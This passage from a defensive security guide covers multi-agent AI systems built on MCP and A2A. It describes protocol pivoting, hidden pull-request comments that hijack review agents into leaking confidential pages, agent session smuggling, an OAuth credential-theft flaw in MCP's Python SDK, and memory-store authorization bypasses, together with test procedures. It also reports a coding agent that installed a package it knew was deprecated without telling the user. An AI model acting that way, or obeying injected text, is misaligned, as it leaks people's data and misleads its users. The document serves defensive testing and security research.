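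AppOmni published a more serious flaw, called BodySnatcher, in January 2026. It let an outsider who knew only a user's email address impersonate that user and run agents as them. This was possible because ServiceNow used the same secret for every customer and required only an email address to link an account. ServiceNow had fixed the flaw in October 2025. Proper authentication would have stopped BodySnatcher, but it would not have prevented the problem found in November, where every identity was genuine.

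### Protocol pivoting

The independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that enter through one agent protocol and use the trust between systems to reach a target through another. Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7 and the French and US governments, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) explains that the attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its developers designed it to do.

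Mohiuddin had described the pattern in June, in a draft posted with the IETF. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, gives four steps:

1. An injected instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service.
3. It delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust.
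4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The draft left this pattern for further analysis. It also presented a scanner for faults in MCP servers. The scanner had run only against purpose-built test servers.

The October reports give details of only two flaws. One, in a Rapid7 tool, had a severity of 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. The other, in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, scored 8. It appears to be the flaw that NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) describes in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The toolbox's web client followed redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted request could send it to an internal address.

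An attacker who can influence one value in a request can exploit that flaw, with or without a misled agent in between. The most severe documented example is therefore better evidence of a missing check in a tool than of misplaced trust between agents.

Syed proposes checking the IP address a hostname resolves to when the tool connects, and again after every redirect. Testers can also apply the scanner's method by hand. They ask the tool to fetch an allowed URL, then one that redirects to a forbidden address, then the forbidden address itself. The tool passes if the first request succeeds and a listener at the forbidden address receives nothing.

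According to the same Russian report, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection. That description fits the first of the four steps and one of the three scenarios in the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*, the one where prompt injections carry over from one protocol to another. But another scenario relies on a malicious agent that impersonates a trusted one. And in the peer route that Lupinacci and colleagues tested, the second agent received a plain command with no manipulative text for an injection filter to find.

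The dispute matters mainly because the fault's name can determine who fixes it. If the travel company records the stranger's refund as a prompt injection, the front-desk agent's developers may improve its filters and close the report. The billing agent would still obey the next agent that someone misleads. If the company records it as a problem between protocols, its testers may look only where MCP connects to A2A. They could then miss a case like the one in Google's repository, where the request passed from one agent to the next as a GitHub comment.

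*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) partly supports each side. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that an agent takes orders from the wrong party. This favours Vervier's view that the attacks are alike. But Chu also argues that a control in one layer of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another, which is a reason to test the handover between agents separately. Chu classified the papers without a second person to check the results.

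### Remedies and their gaps

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization at the tool | Writing the rules and carrying the requester's identity to every tool | Harmful requests within the requester's rights |
| Labels for where instructions came from | Every agent and tool has to preserve them | Text that has lost its label, or a model that disregards it |
| A separate identity for each agent | More accounts and keys to manage | Requests from a genuine agent that someone has misled |
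| A list of who may call whom | Updates whenever an agent's job changes | Forbidden requests between permitted pairs |
| Human approval | Staff time and delay | Requests that look legitimate to the person |

A company that can start with only one of these should choose authorization at the tool. Every refund goes through the payment tool, so a check there works no matter which agent was misled or what its model produced. If the tool requires an employee's token for each refund, it will reject a stranger's order because the order has no token.

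Filters that try to recognise malicious text give weaker protection. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a study of 12 defences in which human attackers got past all of them. The article favours designs such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, in which the model proposes an action and fixed rules outside the model determine whether it is carried out. No production-grade version of CaMeL existed when the article appeared, but a company can put a permission check in front of its payment system without adopting the whole design. The article also warns that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful.

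An attack can pass even a correct check at the tool. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one against Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The security company Manifold Security hid an instruction in a pull request, where reviewers' agents could read it but reviewers could not see it on the web page. A reviewer's agent then started a job in another project, read a confidential page, and posted the contents where the attacker could see them. The reviewer was allowed to do each of these things, so a rule applied to one call at a time would have permitted them all.

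To stop this, the system has to detect that an outsider's text triggered the sequence. Microsoft already marked some outside text, such as wiki pages and build logs, so that the model could distinguish it from instructions. The tool that returned pull requests did not apply these marks, and The Hacker News found that this was still the case on 21 July.

Marks of this kind are only advice to the model. Labels are more reliable if ordinary code attaches them, the tools enforce them, and anything a model writes inherits the least trusted label among the texts the model has read. Under this rule, nearly every task the front-desk agent sends would carry a stranger's label, because that agent reads strangers' messages all day. The company then has to decide which of those tasks the billing agent may still do, such as looking up a refund's status. To test the labels, the tester sends a marked text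 through every agent and tool, asks each agent to summarise it, and checks whether the label still reaches the payment tool.

Lisichkin advises against tying agents to human accounts or long-lived tokens with broad rights. In Google's repository, a sorting agent with its own identity and no collaborator status could not have started the second agent. Separate identities also make the other remedies possible. If the front-desk and billing agents shared an account, the payment tool could not apply different rules to them.

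A list of permitted callers is easy to enforce in code, but it grows quickly. The example's five parties form 20 ordered pairs, and 20 parties would form 380. Blocking every pair by default and listing only the permitted ones keeps the work manageable. The list should also state what each caller may ask for, as the inventory of trust paths does. Even then, the list can't stop a request that reaches its target indirectly, through a series of permitted pairs.

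Google cited human approval as one reason to treat the first ADK report as less serious. Manifold ran its attack with approval prompts turned off, and a prompt might have led the reviewer to question a job in an unrelated project. But in Lisichkin's scenario, the attacker targets the approver by falsifying the comments and reviews that a maintainer would rely on. The approval page for a refund should therefore take the booking, the amount and the requester's name from the payment system's records, not from text an agent wrote.

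### Sending the same request as three senders

To measure implicit trust, the tester sends the billing agent the same request three times, as an outsider, an internal peer and an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others). None of the three is authorized to make the request, which could be for a €1 refund that no employee has approved, on an invented booking. If the company has no orchestrator, the tester can create an identity with that title and no right to order refunds.

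Everything except the sender has to stay the same, including the exact text, the model version, and the billing agent's role instructions, tools and stored memory. Each run starts in a fresh session. The tester should also mix the order of the senders, so that a change in the system halfway through affects all three.

The billing agent's login check will probably reject the outsider before the model reads anything. That is the right result, but it doesn't test the model. The tester therefore runs the series twice, once with the normal settings and once in the isolated copy with the login check opened for the test outsider. In the second series, the billing agent's code also has to pass the caller's identity to the model, or the model will receive three identical requests.

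For every run the tester records what the model chose and what the payment tool decided:

| Model's choice | Tool's decision | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | None, because no call arrived | No evidence about the tool |
| Calls the tool | Refuses | Only the tool stopped the refund |
| Calls the tool | Pays | Failure, whoever the sender was |

If a cautious model refuses to make a payment, the test doesn't show whether the tool would have paid. The tester should therefore also have a script make the payment call with the billing agent's credentials, once on behalf of each of the three senders. The tool must refuse all three calls, then accept a €1 refund that a fictitious employee has properly ordered.

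The model's choices need more runs. Suppose it calls the payment tool in 10 of 100 runs for the outsider and in 20 of 100 for the peer. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

```
√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100  +  0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.05
```

The observed difference of 0.10 is twice the standard error. At these rates, 100 runs per sender can't reliably distinguish a much smaller difference from chance. If the model never calls the tool for one sender, the 3/*n* bound applies to that sender's call rate.

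A clear gap shows that the sender's position affects the model's response, and the company can try to reduce the gap with different role instructions or another model. Equal rates can be just as bad, because if the model attempts the refund in 60% of runs for every sender, the company still depends entirely on the payment tool to block it.

The tester should repeat the series with other wordings, including one that presents the refund as a normal step in the company's procedures, since that kind of framing worked in Lisichkin's test. The last series starts one agent earlier, with an invented customer sending the request to the front-desk agent. The tester checks whether that agent refuses the request, forwards the text unchanged or rewrites it as a task of its own. The tester should look especially closely at rewritten tasks, because the billing agent may receive a request that no longer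 mentions the customer.

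## Admitting tools and agents from outside suppliers

When a test goes badly, the travel company can change its own agents' code and role instructions. It can't change the currency tool or the airline's agent, so its main control over them is deciding whether to admit them and on what terms.

The billing agent's model receives the currency tool's description alongside the company's own instructions, and text in that description can influence how the model uses other tools. The tool's code may hold the company's tokens, sometimes on servers that the company cannot inspect. The supplier can change the description and the code after the company approves them. An internal tool can have the same faults, but the company's own developers review its changes and can read its logs.

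A sound admission procedure has seven steps:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the publisher | Impostors and abandoned projects | A genuine supplier with a flaw or an intruder |
| 2. Verify the package and its version | Code that differs from the approved copy | Faults in the approved copy; code on the supplier's servers |
| 3. Read the tool descriptions | Instructions and inputs that the job doesn't need | Text in the tool's results; later changes |
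| 4. Grant a separate, narrow credential | Use of a stolen token at other systems | Misuse within the permissions granted |
| 5. Limit network access | Data and credentials sent to unknown addresses | Data sent to the supplier, which may lose it |
| 6. Watch for changes | New descriptions, packages and permissions | New behaviour behind the same description |
| 7. Rehearse removal | Tokens and copies that still work afterwards | Data that the supplier has already copied |

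### The publisher

Anyone can publish a package under a plausible name, so the company should find the package through a link on the supplier's own website or in the contract. For the airline's agent, the company verifies the Agent Card against a key agreed in advance.

A package from a genuine publisher may no longer be maintained. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on agents that set up MCP servers for developers. When asked for a GitHub tool, one agent installed an old server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The old server's repository is archived with a warning that it will get no security updates. In 98% of the sessions studied, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from its model's training data. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed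 or suggested a deprecated server, so the figure does not show how often agents choose deprecated servers.

One of the old servers lets an agent control a web browser. Prompt injection can make the server start any program on the machine, and the maintainers will not fix this. Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it is not enough. In one session, the agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

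A person should keep the list of approved packages, and the program that starts tools should refuse everything else. To test this, the tester asks a coding agent in the isolated copy to install a currency tool, without naming a package. The installation must fail unless the agent picks the approved one.

### The package and its version

A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes. If the company records the hash of the package it reviewed, the installer can refuse any other file, even one with the same version number. Specifying only the version is weaker, partly because it may not cover the other packages the tool depends on.

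Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server in the lab of Corelight, a security company, that was configured to run one fixed release but ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the library that handles JSON Web Tokens. The launcher had installed the right release but ignored the server's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency.

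Corelight then installed five servers once each from lock files with hashes and turned off their update checks. In 457 starts over the next two weeks, the installed packages always matched the original list. But frozen packages become outdated, and when Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone therefore has to check for newly discovered vulnerabilities and approve updates. James Lagermann, who found the problem at Corelight, checks the servers he maintains every night and updates a vulnerable one the next morning.

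Many publishers also sign their packages. A signed update can still be harmful if an intruder changed the code before the publisher signed it, if the project has a new and dishonest owner, or if a developer made a mistake. A matching hash shows only that the company reviewed this exact code, and the reviewer may have missed something. Neither check covers a remote tool, because the company never receives its code.

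The tester can check this step with a private package registry that replaces one dependency with a harmless marked file under the same version number. The installation must stop. The tester should also start the approved tool 20 times, clearing the launcher's cache between starts, and compare the installed packages with the approved list each time.

### Descriptions and schemas

The reviewer should fetch the tool list with the billing agent's test identity, since a server can send different lists to different clients. The reviewer should then read the raw text, because a formatted page can hide characters that the model still receives. A currency tool needs only an amount and two currencies. If it also has an input called `notes`, and its description includes an instruction to fill that input with details about the traveller, an otherwise normal call will send personal data to the supplier.

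The client's ordinary code also processes these lists. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python SDK for MCP. A tool can publish a schema for its results that refers to other documents. The SDK's client fetched those documents, so a server could make it request an address inside the company's network or read a local file. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' release notes, shows that versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 resolve only references within the schema. To test a client, the tester puts a reference to a listener in the fake currency tool's schema, calls the tool and checks that the listener receives nothing, as it should.

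### A separate credential for each supplier

If two suppliers share a key, the company can't revoke one supplier's access without interrupting the other's, and the logs won't show which of them used it. Each supplier therefore needs its own credential, with only the permissions its job requires.

Giving each tool its own key helps little if every tool can read all the keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* warns that the usual setup for local tools stores their keys in one plain-text file. Each tool runs with the user's permissions, so it can read the other tools' keys. The company should run each local tool under its own account and give it only its own key.

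Surveys suggest that careless handling of credentials is common. The security company Astrix found that 53% of about 5,200 MCP servers relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports a newer Hush Security analysis of about 82,000 public configuration files. In 12% of the fields meant for a credential, someone had written the credential directly into the file. About a quarter of those credentials were of types that give broad access and are designed never to expire.

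The two surveys do not show a trend, because Astrix counted servers and Hush counted fields in users' files. Hush did not test the credentials, so some may no longer have worked. Its figures also do not cover files that companies keep private.

To test a supplier's credential, the tester tries it on each of the company's agents and tools, and on every operation the supplier's own tool offers. Any request outside the agreed permissions must fail.

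### Breaches at Klue and Mittwald

Limiting what a supplier's credential can access matters most when the supplier loses it. Klue, a market intelligence platform, held OAuth tokens for its customers' sales systems. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), attackers entered Klue's systems on 11 June 2026 with an old credential made for an abandoned prototype. They pushed out a code update that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and at least six other services, then used the tokens to copy data from customers' sales systems.

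The harmful update came from inside Klue's own systems, so a signature added at release would have covered it like any other update.

Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, counted at least five security companies that had confirmed by 22 June that they were affected by the breach. The tokens' scopes allowed access to at least the data that was stolen. The security company Huntress lost business contacts and price quotes. LastPass, which makes a password manager, lost customers' names, addresses and support case information, according to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026). It did not lose customers' password vaults, which were not connected to Klue.

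SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports up to 700 victims, but that figure covers a year-long campaign that used two other suppliers, Drift and Gainsight, as well as Klue. SC Media attributes the campaign to ShinyHunters, while Huntress attributes the Klue breach to another group, Icarus, which has claimed responsibility. The figure of 700 is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies Klue's tokens exposed.

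Signature and audience checks would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers presented genuine tokens to the services they were made for. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss. A service could also accept a supplier's token only from the supplier's own network addresses, which would block a thief who copies the token to another machine but not an intruder who sends requests from the supplier's servers. Key binding has the same weakness if the supplier keeps the key and the token on the same server.

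An MCP server can expose its customers in a similar way. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server lets customers' AI assistants manage their accounts. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, which grant access without a new login, and compromised 56 customer projects.

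### The login flaw in MCP's Python SDK

A hostile tool server may also be able to collect credentials the company never meant to give it. An MCP client relies on the tool server to identify the authorization server, and the authorization server's metadata gives the address for requesting tokens. A hostile tool server can therefore direct the client to metadata written by an attacker.

The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains how a malicious server could steal credentials from clients built with the official Python SDK. These clients did not always check the issuer, the name of the authorization server that the metadata belongs to. The metadata could therefore name the real login service but give the attacker's address for requesting tokens.

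The client then sent the attacker its client secret, the password that identifies the program to the login service. If a person had logged in, it also sent the one-time login code and the random secret that protects the code. In a test, Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, used stolen credentials to get a valid token from the real service. When a person had to approve the login, they saw the genuine approval page, so nothing looked wrong.

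| | Details of the flaw |
|---|---|
| Official advisory | GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99 |
| Affected versions | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1, and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 |
| Fixed versions | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, both released on 7 September 2026 |
| Severity | 7.5 out of 10 for clients that log in without a person; 6.5 if a person must start the login |
| Affected programs | Clients that use the SDK's OAuth login over HTTP |
| Unaffected programs | Servers built with the SDK, clients of local tools, and clients that attach their own tokens |

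On 29 September the flaw still had no CVE number, so a scanner that relied on those numbers could have missed it. Before the fix, felixbillieres had described a similar attack in *mcp oauth metadata credential theft*. Anthropic confirmed that the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate.

The issuer in the metadata must exactly match the one the client used to build the metadata's URL. For example, under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), a client must reject metadata fetched from `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` as its issuer. According to Releasebot, version 2.0 of the SDK made this check when the tool's server published a document listing its authorization servers, but skipped it on the older discovery path that clients use when there is no such document. Version 2.2.0 checks the issuer on both paths, and version 1.30.0 added the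 same protection to the older release line.

Matching names don't show that the client should trust the login service. An attacker can run a login service whose metadata correctly names itself, and a client with a fixed secret might send the secret there. For clients that log in without a person, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the only login service that may receive the credentials. Without it, the client uses whichever login service it discovers, according to Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*. Version 3.0 will require the setting, but version 1.30.0 only issues a warning, which Python hides by default.

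After upgrading, operators should clear stored client registrations, because the old ones are not tied to a login service. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, operators should also replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens.

The fix suggests a set of negative tests. The tester needs a fake currency tool, a test login service, and a listener that imitates a second login service. The client holds a marked secret for the test login service:

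| What the fake tool does | Required result |
|---|---|
| Points to the listener, whose metadata names the test login service as issuer | The client reports an issuer mismatch and stops |
| Lists no authorization servers, and serves the same false metadata itself | The client reports an issuer mismatch and stops |
| Points to the listener, whose metadata names the listener | A client with a fixed secret stops; a client that registers automatically may register again, but must not send the marked secret |
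| Redirects the client's request to the listener | The client does not follow |
| Points to the test login service, with correct metadata | The client gets a token |

The listener may record a request for its metadata, which is a normal part of discovery. The client fails if the listener receives the marked secret or a login code from the test login service. The redirect test covers a separate flaw listed by GitLab, in which the SDK's client followed redirects to other hosts and sent them credentials such as API keys. The tester should repeat the set of tests for every login method the company's clients use.

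### Network limits and locally launched tools

A list of permitted addresses also defends against this attack by stopping the client from connecting to the attacker's machine. The billing agent's MCP client needs to reach only the currency tool and the supplier's login service. A local tool needs its own list, which may be empty.

Without such limits, a tool can often reach many systems. According to Help Net Security, the MCP servers on one Corelight workstation had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week. To test the limits, the tester tries to connect from inside the tool's process to a permitted address, which should succeed, and then to an unlisted outside address and another machine on the company's network, which should both fail.

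Local tools carry a further risk, because an MCP client starts them by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026 OX Security called this a systemic vulnerability. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* says OX's researchers found it in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users supply the command. The server ran any command it was given, even if the tool then failed to start and the user saw an error. The researchers traced the cause to MCP's official code and said they had run commands on six companies' live services. TechRadar's *Experts flag potentially critical security issues at heart of Anthropic MCP* reports more than 200,000 instances that were exposed, though not necessarily broken into.

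Anthropic, which created MCP, said the behaviour was expected. It said the flaw was not a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. It later advised caution with local tools and said developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers can't be expected to find and fix a risk that comes with the official SDKs.

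Anthropic is right that code for launching tools has to run commands, and that the SDK can't distinguish the commands an operator wanted from others. But Anthropic's point about approval does not fit GPT Researcher well, because the user who supplies a command may not own the server that runs it. Safer defaults in the SDKs, such as a short list of permitted commands, would protect many programs at once but break some that rely on launching other commands.

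The travel company has to secure its own systems whichever side is right. Its operators should set each command in advance, and no text from a user or a model should become part of it. To test this, the tester submits a tool configuration containing a command that creates an empty marked file, through every interface that accepts configurations. The system passes only if the file does not appear. An error message is not enough, because the commands in OX's test ran despite the error.

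### Remote agents that add instructions during a conversation

The airline's agent has its own model, so it can adapt its messages to the front-desk agent's replies. A hostile agent could answer several questions correctly and then ask for details of other bookings, as if it needed them to finish the task. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this attack agent session smuggling. The earlier replies, still in the front-desk agent's context, may make the new request seem routine. The customer may see only the final answer.

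Reading the Agent Card won't reveal this behaviour, and a trial with single questions probably won't either. The tester should program the imitation airline agent to behave normally for several turns and then ask about a refund on a different invented booking. The front-desk agent has permission to check refund statuses, so a scope check won't block the request. The test passes if the billing agent's log shows no query about the other booking and no details of that booking reach the airline's agent.

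The tester should place the request at different points in the conversation and repeat each version. Code can give firmer protection by limiting the front-desk agent to one booking while its task with the airline's agent is open.

### Changes after approval

For each supplier, the company should record the approved packages, tool list, permissions and login service. Whenever the billing agent's client fetches the tool list, ordinary code can compare the list's hash with the approved one. The code needs to put the list into a canonical form before hashing it, or a harmless change of order will block the tools. If the hashes differ, the client should withhold the changed tools from the model until a reviewer has seen exactly what changed.

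The tester can have the fake currency tool change one word of its description, then add an optional input. In another run, the tool sends the changed tool list only after the tenth request, in case the client checks the list only when it first connects. The model must not receive any of the changed text before approval.

A remote supplier can also start storing travellers' data without changing the tool's description, so comparing tool lists won't detect it. Daily test conversions with known answers can show that the rates are wrong, but not that the supplier is keeping copies of the data.

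### A rehearsal of removal

A customer can't rely on the supplier to cut off access in time. Huntress says that Klue's general alert of 13 June did not identify the affected customers, according to Help Net Security. Salesforce disabled its connection to Klue's app on 17 June, six days after the attackers got in. The travel company should be able to remove a supplier itself, in this order:

1. Block the supplier's network connections.
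2. Revoke its access tokens and refresh tokens at the services that issued them.
3. Remove the tool from every agent's configuration, and delete saved packages, tool lists and login registrations.
4. Withdraw the supplier's keys and its permission to call the company's agents.
5. Ask the supplier to delete the data it holds.

Deleting a credential from a configuration file does not revoke it, and copies may remain. Hush examined the history of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials. In 243 of them, someone had removed a secret from the current file but an earlier version still contained it, according to Help Net Security.

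The package may also remain available to download. According to Help Net Security, the public registry npm does not let an owner remove a package if it has several owners, was downloaded 300 or more times in the past week, or is needed by another public package. The company therefore has to block the package in its own systems.

Before the rehearsal, the tester saves a copy of every test credential the supplier holds. Afterwards, the tester tries each one from an outside machine, and all of them must fail. The company should record how long it took, from the order to remove the supplier, for all the credentials to fail. The tester then rebuilds the agents from their usual installation files to check that the tool doesn't come back. A refund in a foreign currency will show how the billing agent works without the tool. The agent should report that it has no exchange rate, because a model might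 otherwise supply an old one from memory.

The rehearsal should include suppliers whose trials ended long ago. According to Help Net Security, Klue traced its breach to a credential that came from a limited pilot project in 2022 and still worked four years later.

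## Keeping restricted memory closed to other agents

Removing a supplier ends its access to the company's systems, but text from its tool may stay in the agents' memory. Travellers' details also spread beyond the place they were first stored. For example, the canary passport note starts in the records agent's store, but once an employee has worked on the booking with an agent's help, copies or summaries of the note may also be in chat histories, caches and logs. Each of these places needs its own access check.

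### Where agents keep memory

A store can apply a rule about people only if it knows which person a read is for. Often it sees only the program that connects:

| Store | Example | Identity it normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | A traveller's chat with the front-desk agent | A user or session ID supplied by the agent's program |
| Task records | The billing agent's record of a refund | The calling agent, and a person only if the token names one |
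| Searchable document store | Passport notes that an agent can search by meaning | The records agent's own account |
| Shared scratchpad | Notes that agents leave for each other during a job | Often one account that all the agents share |
| Cache | A saved answer to a repeated question | Often none, because the lookup compares only the question |
| Logs | Copies of tool calls and replies | The engineer or monitoring program that opens them |

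These arrangements are common but not universal, so the tester should record the identity that actually reaches each store.

FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, ties a background task to the client's ID and, if the token identifies a user, to the user's ID too. It needs both because all users share one client ID on some servers. A task from an anonymous caller has no owner.

The travel company has a similar problem, because every traveller's refund query reaches the billing agent through the front-desk agent. If the billing agent files all the resulting tasks under `front-desk-agent`, one traveller's question can retrieve another's refund details, even though the billing agent's check works as its developers intended.

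### Three routes to a forbidden read

An agent can get a passport note it should not see in three ways:

- The store accepts a token that permits too much.
- The store trusts an identifier that the caller supplied.
- An agent with access repeats the note to an agent without it.

A token is too broad if, for example, it lets the front-desk agent read notes as well as file them.

A user ID identifies the caller, so the memory store should take it from the verified token. mem0, software that gives agents a long-term memory, had a component that accepted any user ID without a login. Outsiders could read, write and delete other people's memories, according to *CVE-2026-59705* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. A login alone does not fix this. Aikido's *agno is vulnerable to Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* (2026) describes an agent framework that verified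 the caller's token but could still act on a different identity named in the request. Version 2.6.5 of the framework takes the user ID from the token.

The caller supplies a record's ID, so the store must check whether that caller may open the record. AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, lacked this check. Walker (2026), in *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT*, explains that any logged-in user who knew a chat's session ID could take over the chat, read its full history and lock out its owner. In Mastra, another agent framework, the ownership check depended on an optional setting. Without that setting, logged-in callers could list every conversation thread and read other people's, according to Rapid7's entry for CVE-2026-82273.

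Repetition by an agent with access needs no fault in the store. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often agents pass on details that a task does not require. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Across 4,979 runs with five models, most of them from 2024, at least one unneeded field appeared in these places when several agents worked together:

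| Place | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Final answer to the user | 27.2% |

Half the scenarios involved no attack. The study counts any unneeded field as a leak, even if the receiving agent had permission to read it, so the figures measure oversharing rather than break-ins. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Leaks occurred in 68.9% of runs, so such checks would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak.

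Repairing one route does nothing for the other two:

| Repair | Over-broad token | Trusted identifier | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unneeded permissions from tokens | Closed | Open, because an employee who may read one note can still name another | Open |
| Take the user from the token and check each record's owner | Open, if the token makes the agent a permitted reader of every note | Closed | Open |
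| Control what an agent with access may pass on | Open | Open | Closed |

### A2A's rules for task records

The record of a refund task may hold a traveller's name, booking and complaint. A2A Protocol requires an authorization check on every operation, including opening a task. Ghumare writes that having a task's ID should not be enough to grant access.

Task lists must show only the tasks that the caller may see, even if the request contains no filter. Before version 1.0 introduced these lists, a caller without a task's ID had no standard way to find the task. Model Context Protocol's proposal for long-running tasks notes that many servers cannot tie a task to a caller. On those servers, the task's ID is the only defence, and the proposal describes offering any list as unsafe.

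A task list can also reveal restricted information through its total. A2A requires each reply to include `totalSize`, the number of tasks across all pages. If the agent counts tasks before applying permissions, a traveller with one refund may learn that the company has 4,812 refunds.

The official Java SDK for A2A makes access checks on tasks optional. Version 1.1.0 added per-user task authorization, according to WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026). A developer has to supply the code that decides who owns a task. According to A2A Project's *A2A Server*, the SDK then requires read access to open a task or subscribe to its updates, and write access to cancel it, send it another message or register a web address for its updates.

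Even with those checks in place, a message could refer to related tasks by ID, and the SDK would load them without checking whether the sender could read them. An unauthorized caller could use this to find out whether a task existed, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*. Version 1.2.0 checks every referenced task. It also refuses access if a developer has configured authorization but the caller's identity is missing. If nobody has configured authorization, the SDK's read check still allows everything, so upgrading alone does not protect tasks.

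The fix covered all three transports that the SDK supports for A2A requests. A tester should try each task operation over every transport the agent offers. A2A has ten operations that can involve an existing task, so an agent with all three transports needs 30 tests for each forbidden caller.

### What different refusals reveal

Suppose the records agent opens a task whenever a traveller has a visa problem, and builds its ID from the booking code. A stranger who knows some booking codes requests two tasks:

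| Task requested | Leaky agent | Safe agent |
|---|---|---|
| `visa-K4T9`, which belongs to someone else | 403, not permitted | 404, not found |
| `visa-M2X7`, which does not exist | 404, not found | 404, not found |

The leaky agent refuses both requests, yet the stranger now knows that the traveller on booking K4T9 has a visa problem.

If task IDs run from 1 upwards without gaps, an agent can also work out how many tasks there are. About 20 requests will find the newest of up to a million, because each answer shows whether an ID exists and so halves the remaining range. Repeating the search a day later gives the number of new tasks. Long random IDs prevent this guessing, but they appear in messages and logs, and anyone who finds one can still test whether the task exists.

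Developers can easily make this mistake by following the A2A specification. It forbids servers to reveal that a resource exists to callers who may not access it, and recommends against distinguishing "does not exist" from "not authorized". But it also lists an attempt to open another user's task as an example of an authorization error, with status code 403. If a developer follows that example and returns 404 for missing tasks, unauthorized callers can tell from the status code whether a task exists. Returning the protocol's `TaskNotFoundError` in both cases prevents this.

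Other operations can reveal the same information. Cancelling a finished task produces a different error from cancelling one that doesn't exist. If the agent checks the task's state before the caller's rights, an unauthorized caller learns that the task exists and has finished. The tester should try each operation on a running task and a finished task that the caller isn't allowed to access, and on a made-up task ID. The three replies must be identical except for the requested ID and the time.

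Response times can differ too, because an agent may look up a record before it checks permission. A2A requires agents to check permission before running any query that could reveal a record's existence. The tester can send 200 requests for forbidden tasks and 200 for invented ones in mixed order, then compare the median response times.

### Default roles in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its starter toolkit sets up resources for a new agent, including a memory store and a role that defines the agent's permissions. Unit 42 found that the default role let an agent read the memory of any other AgentCore agent in the same AWS account, using only the ID of that agent's memory store.

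The role also gave away that ID. It let the agent download the packaged software of any other agent in the account, and Unit 42 found a memory ID in a settings file inside one such package. An attacker who controlled a minor agent could therefore take these steps:

1. Download the package of a more valuable agent.
2. Find its memory ID.
3. Read that agent's stored conversations or plant false ones.

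The role allowed agents to start one another as well, including agents with more rights.

Unit 42 reported this to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS sent clarifications on 28 January 2026, and its documentation now warns that the default roles are for development and testing. AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 published its report on 8 April, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. On 22 June, Torkura's *AgentCore or AgentSore* (2026) demonstrated the attack and still described the toolkit as shipping the broad role.

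As AWS says, a company should write a narrower role before going live. But a warning in the documentation does not change roles that companies have already created, and Unit 42 does not estimate how many production agents use them.

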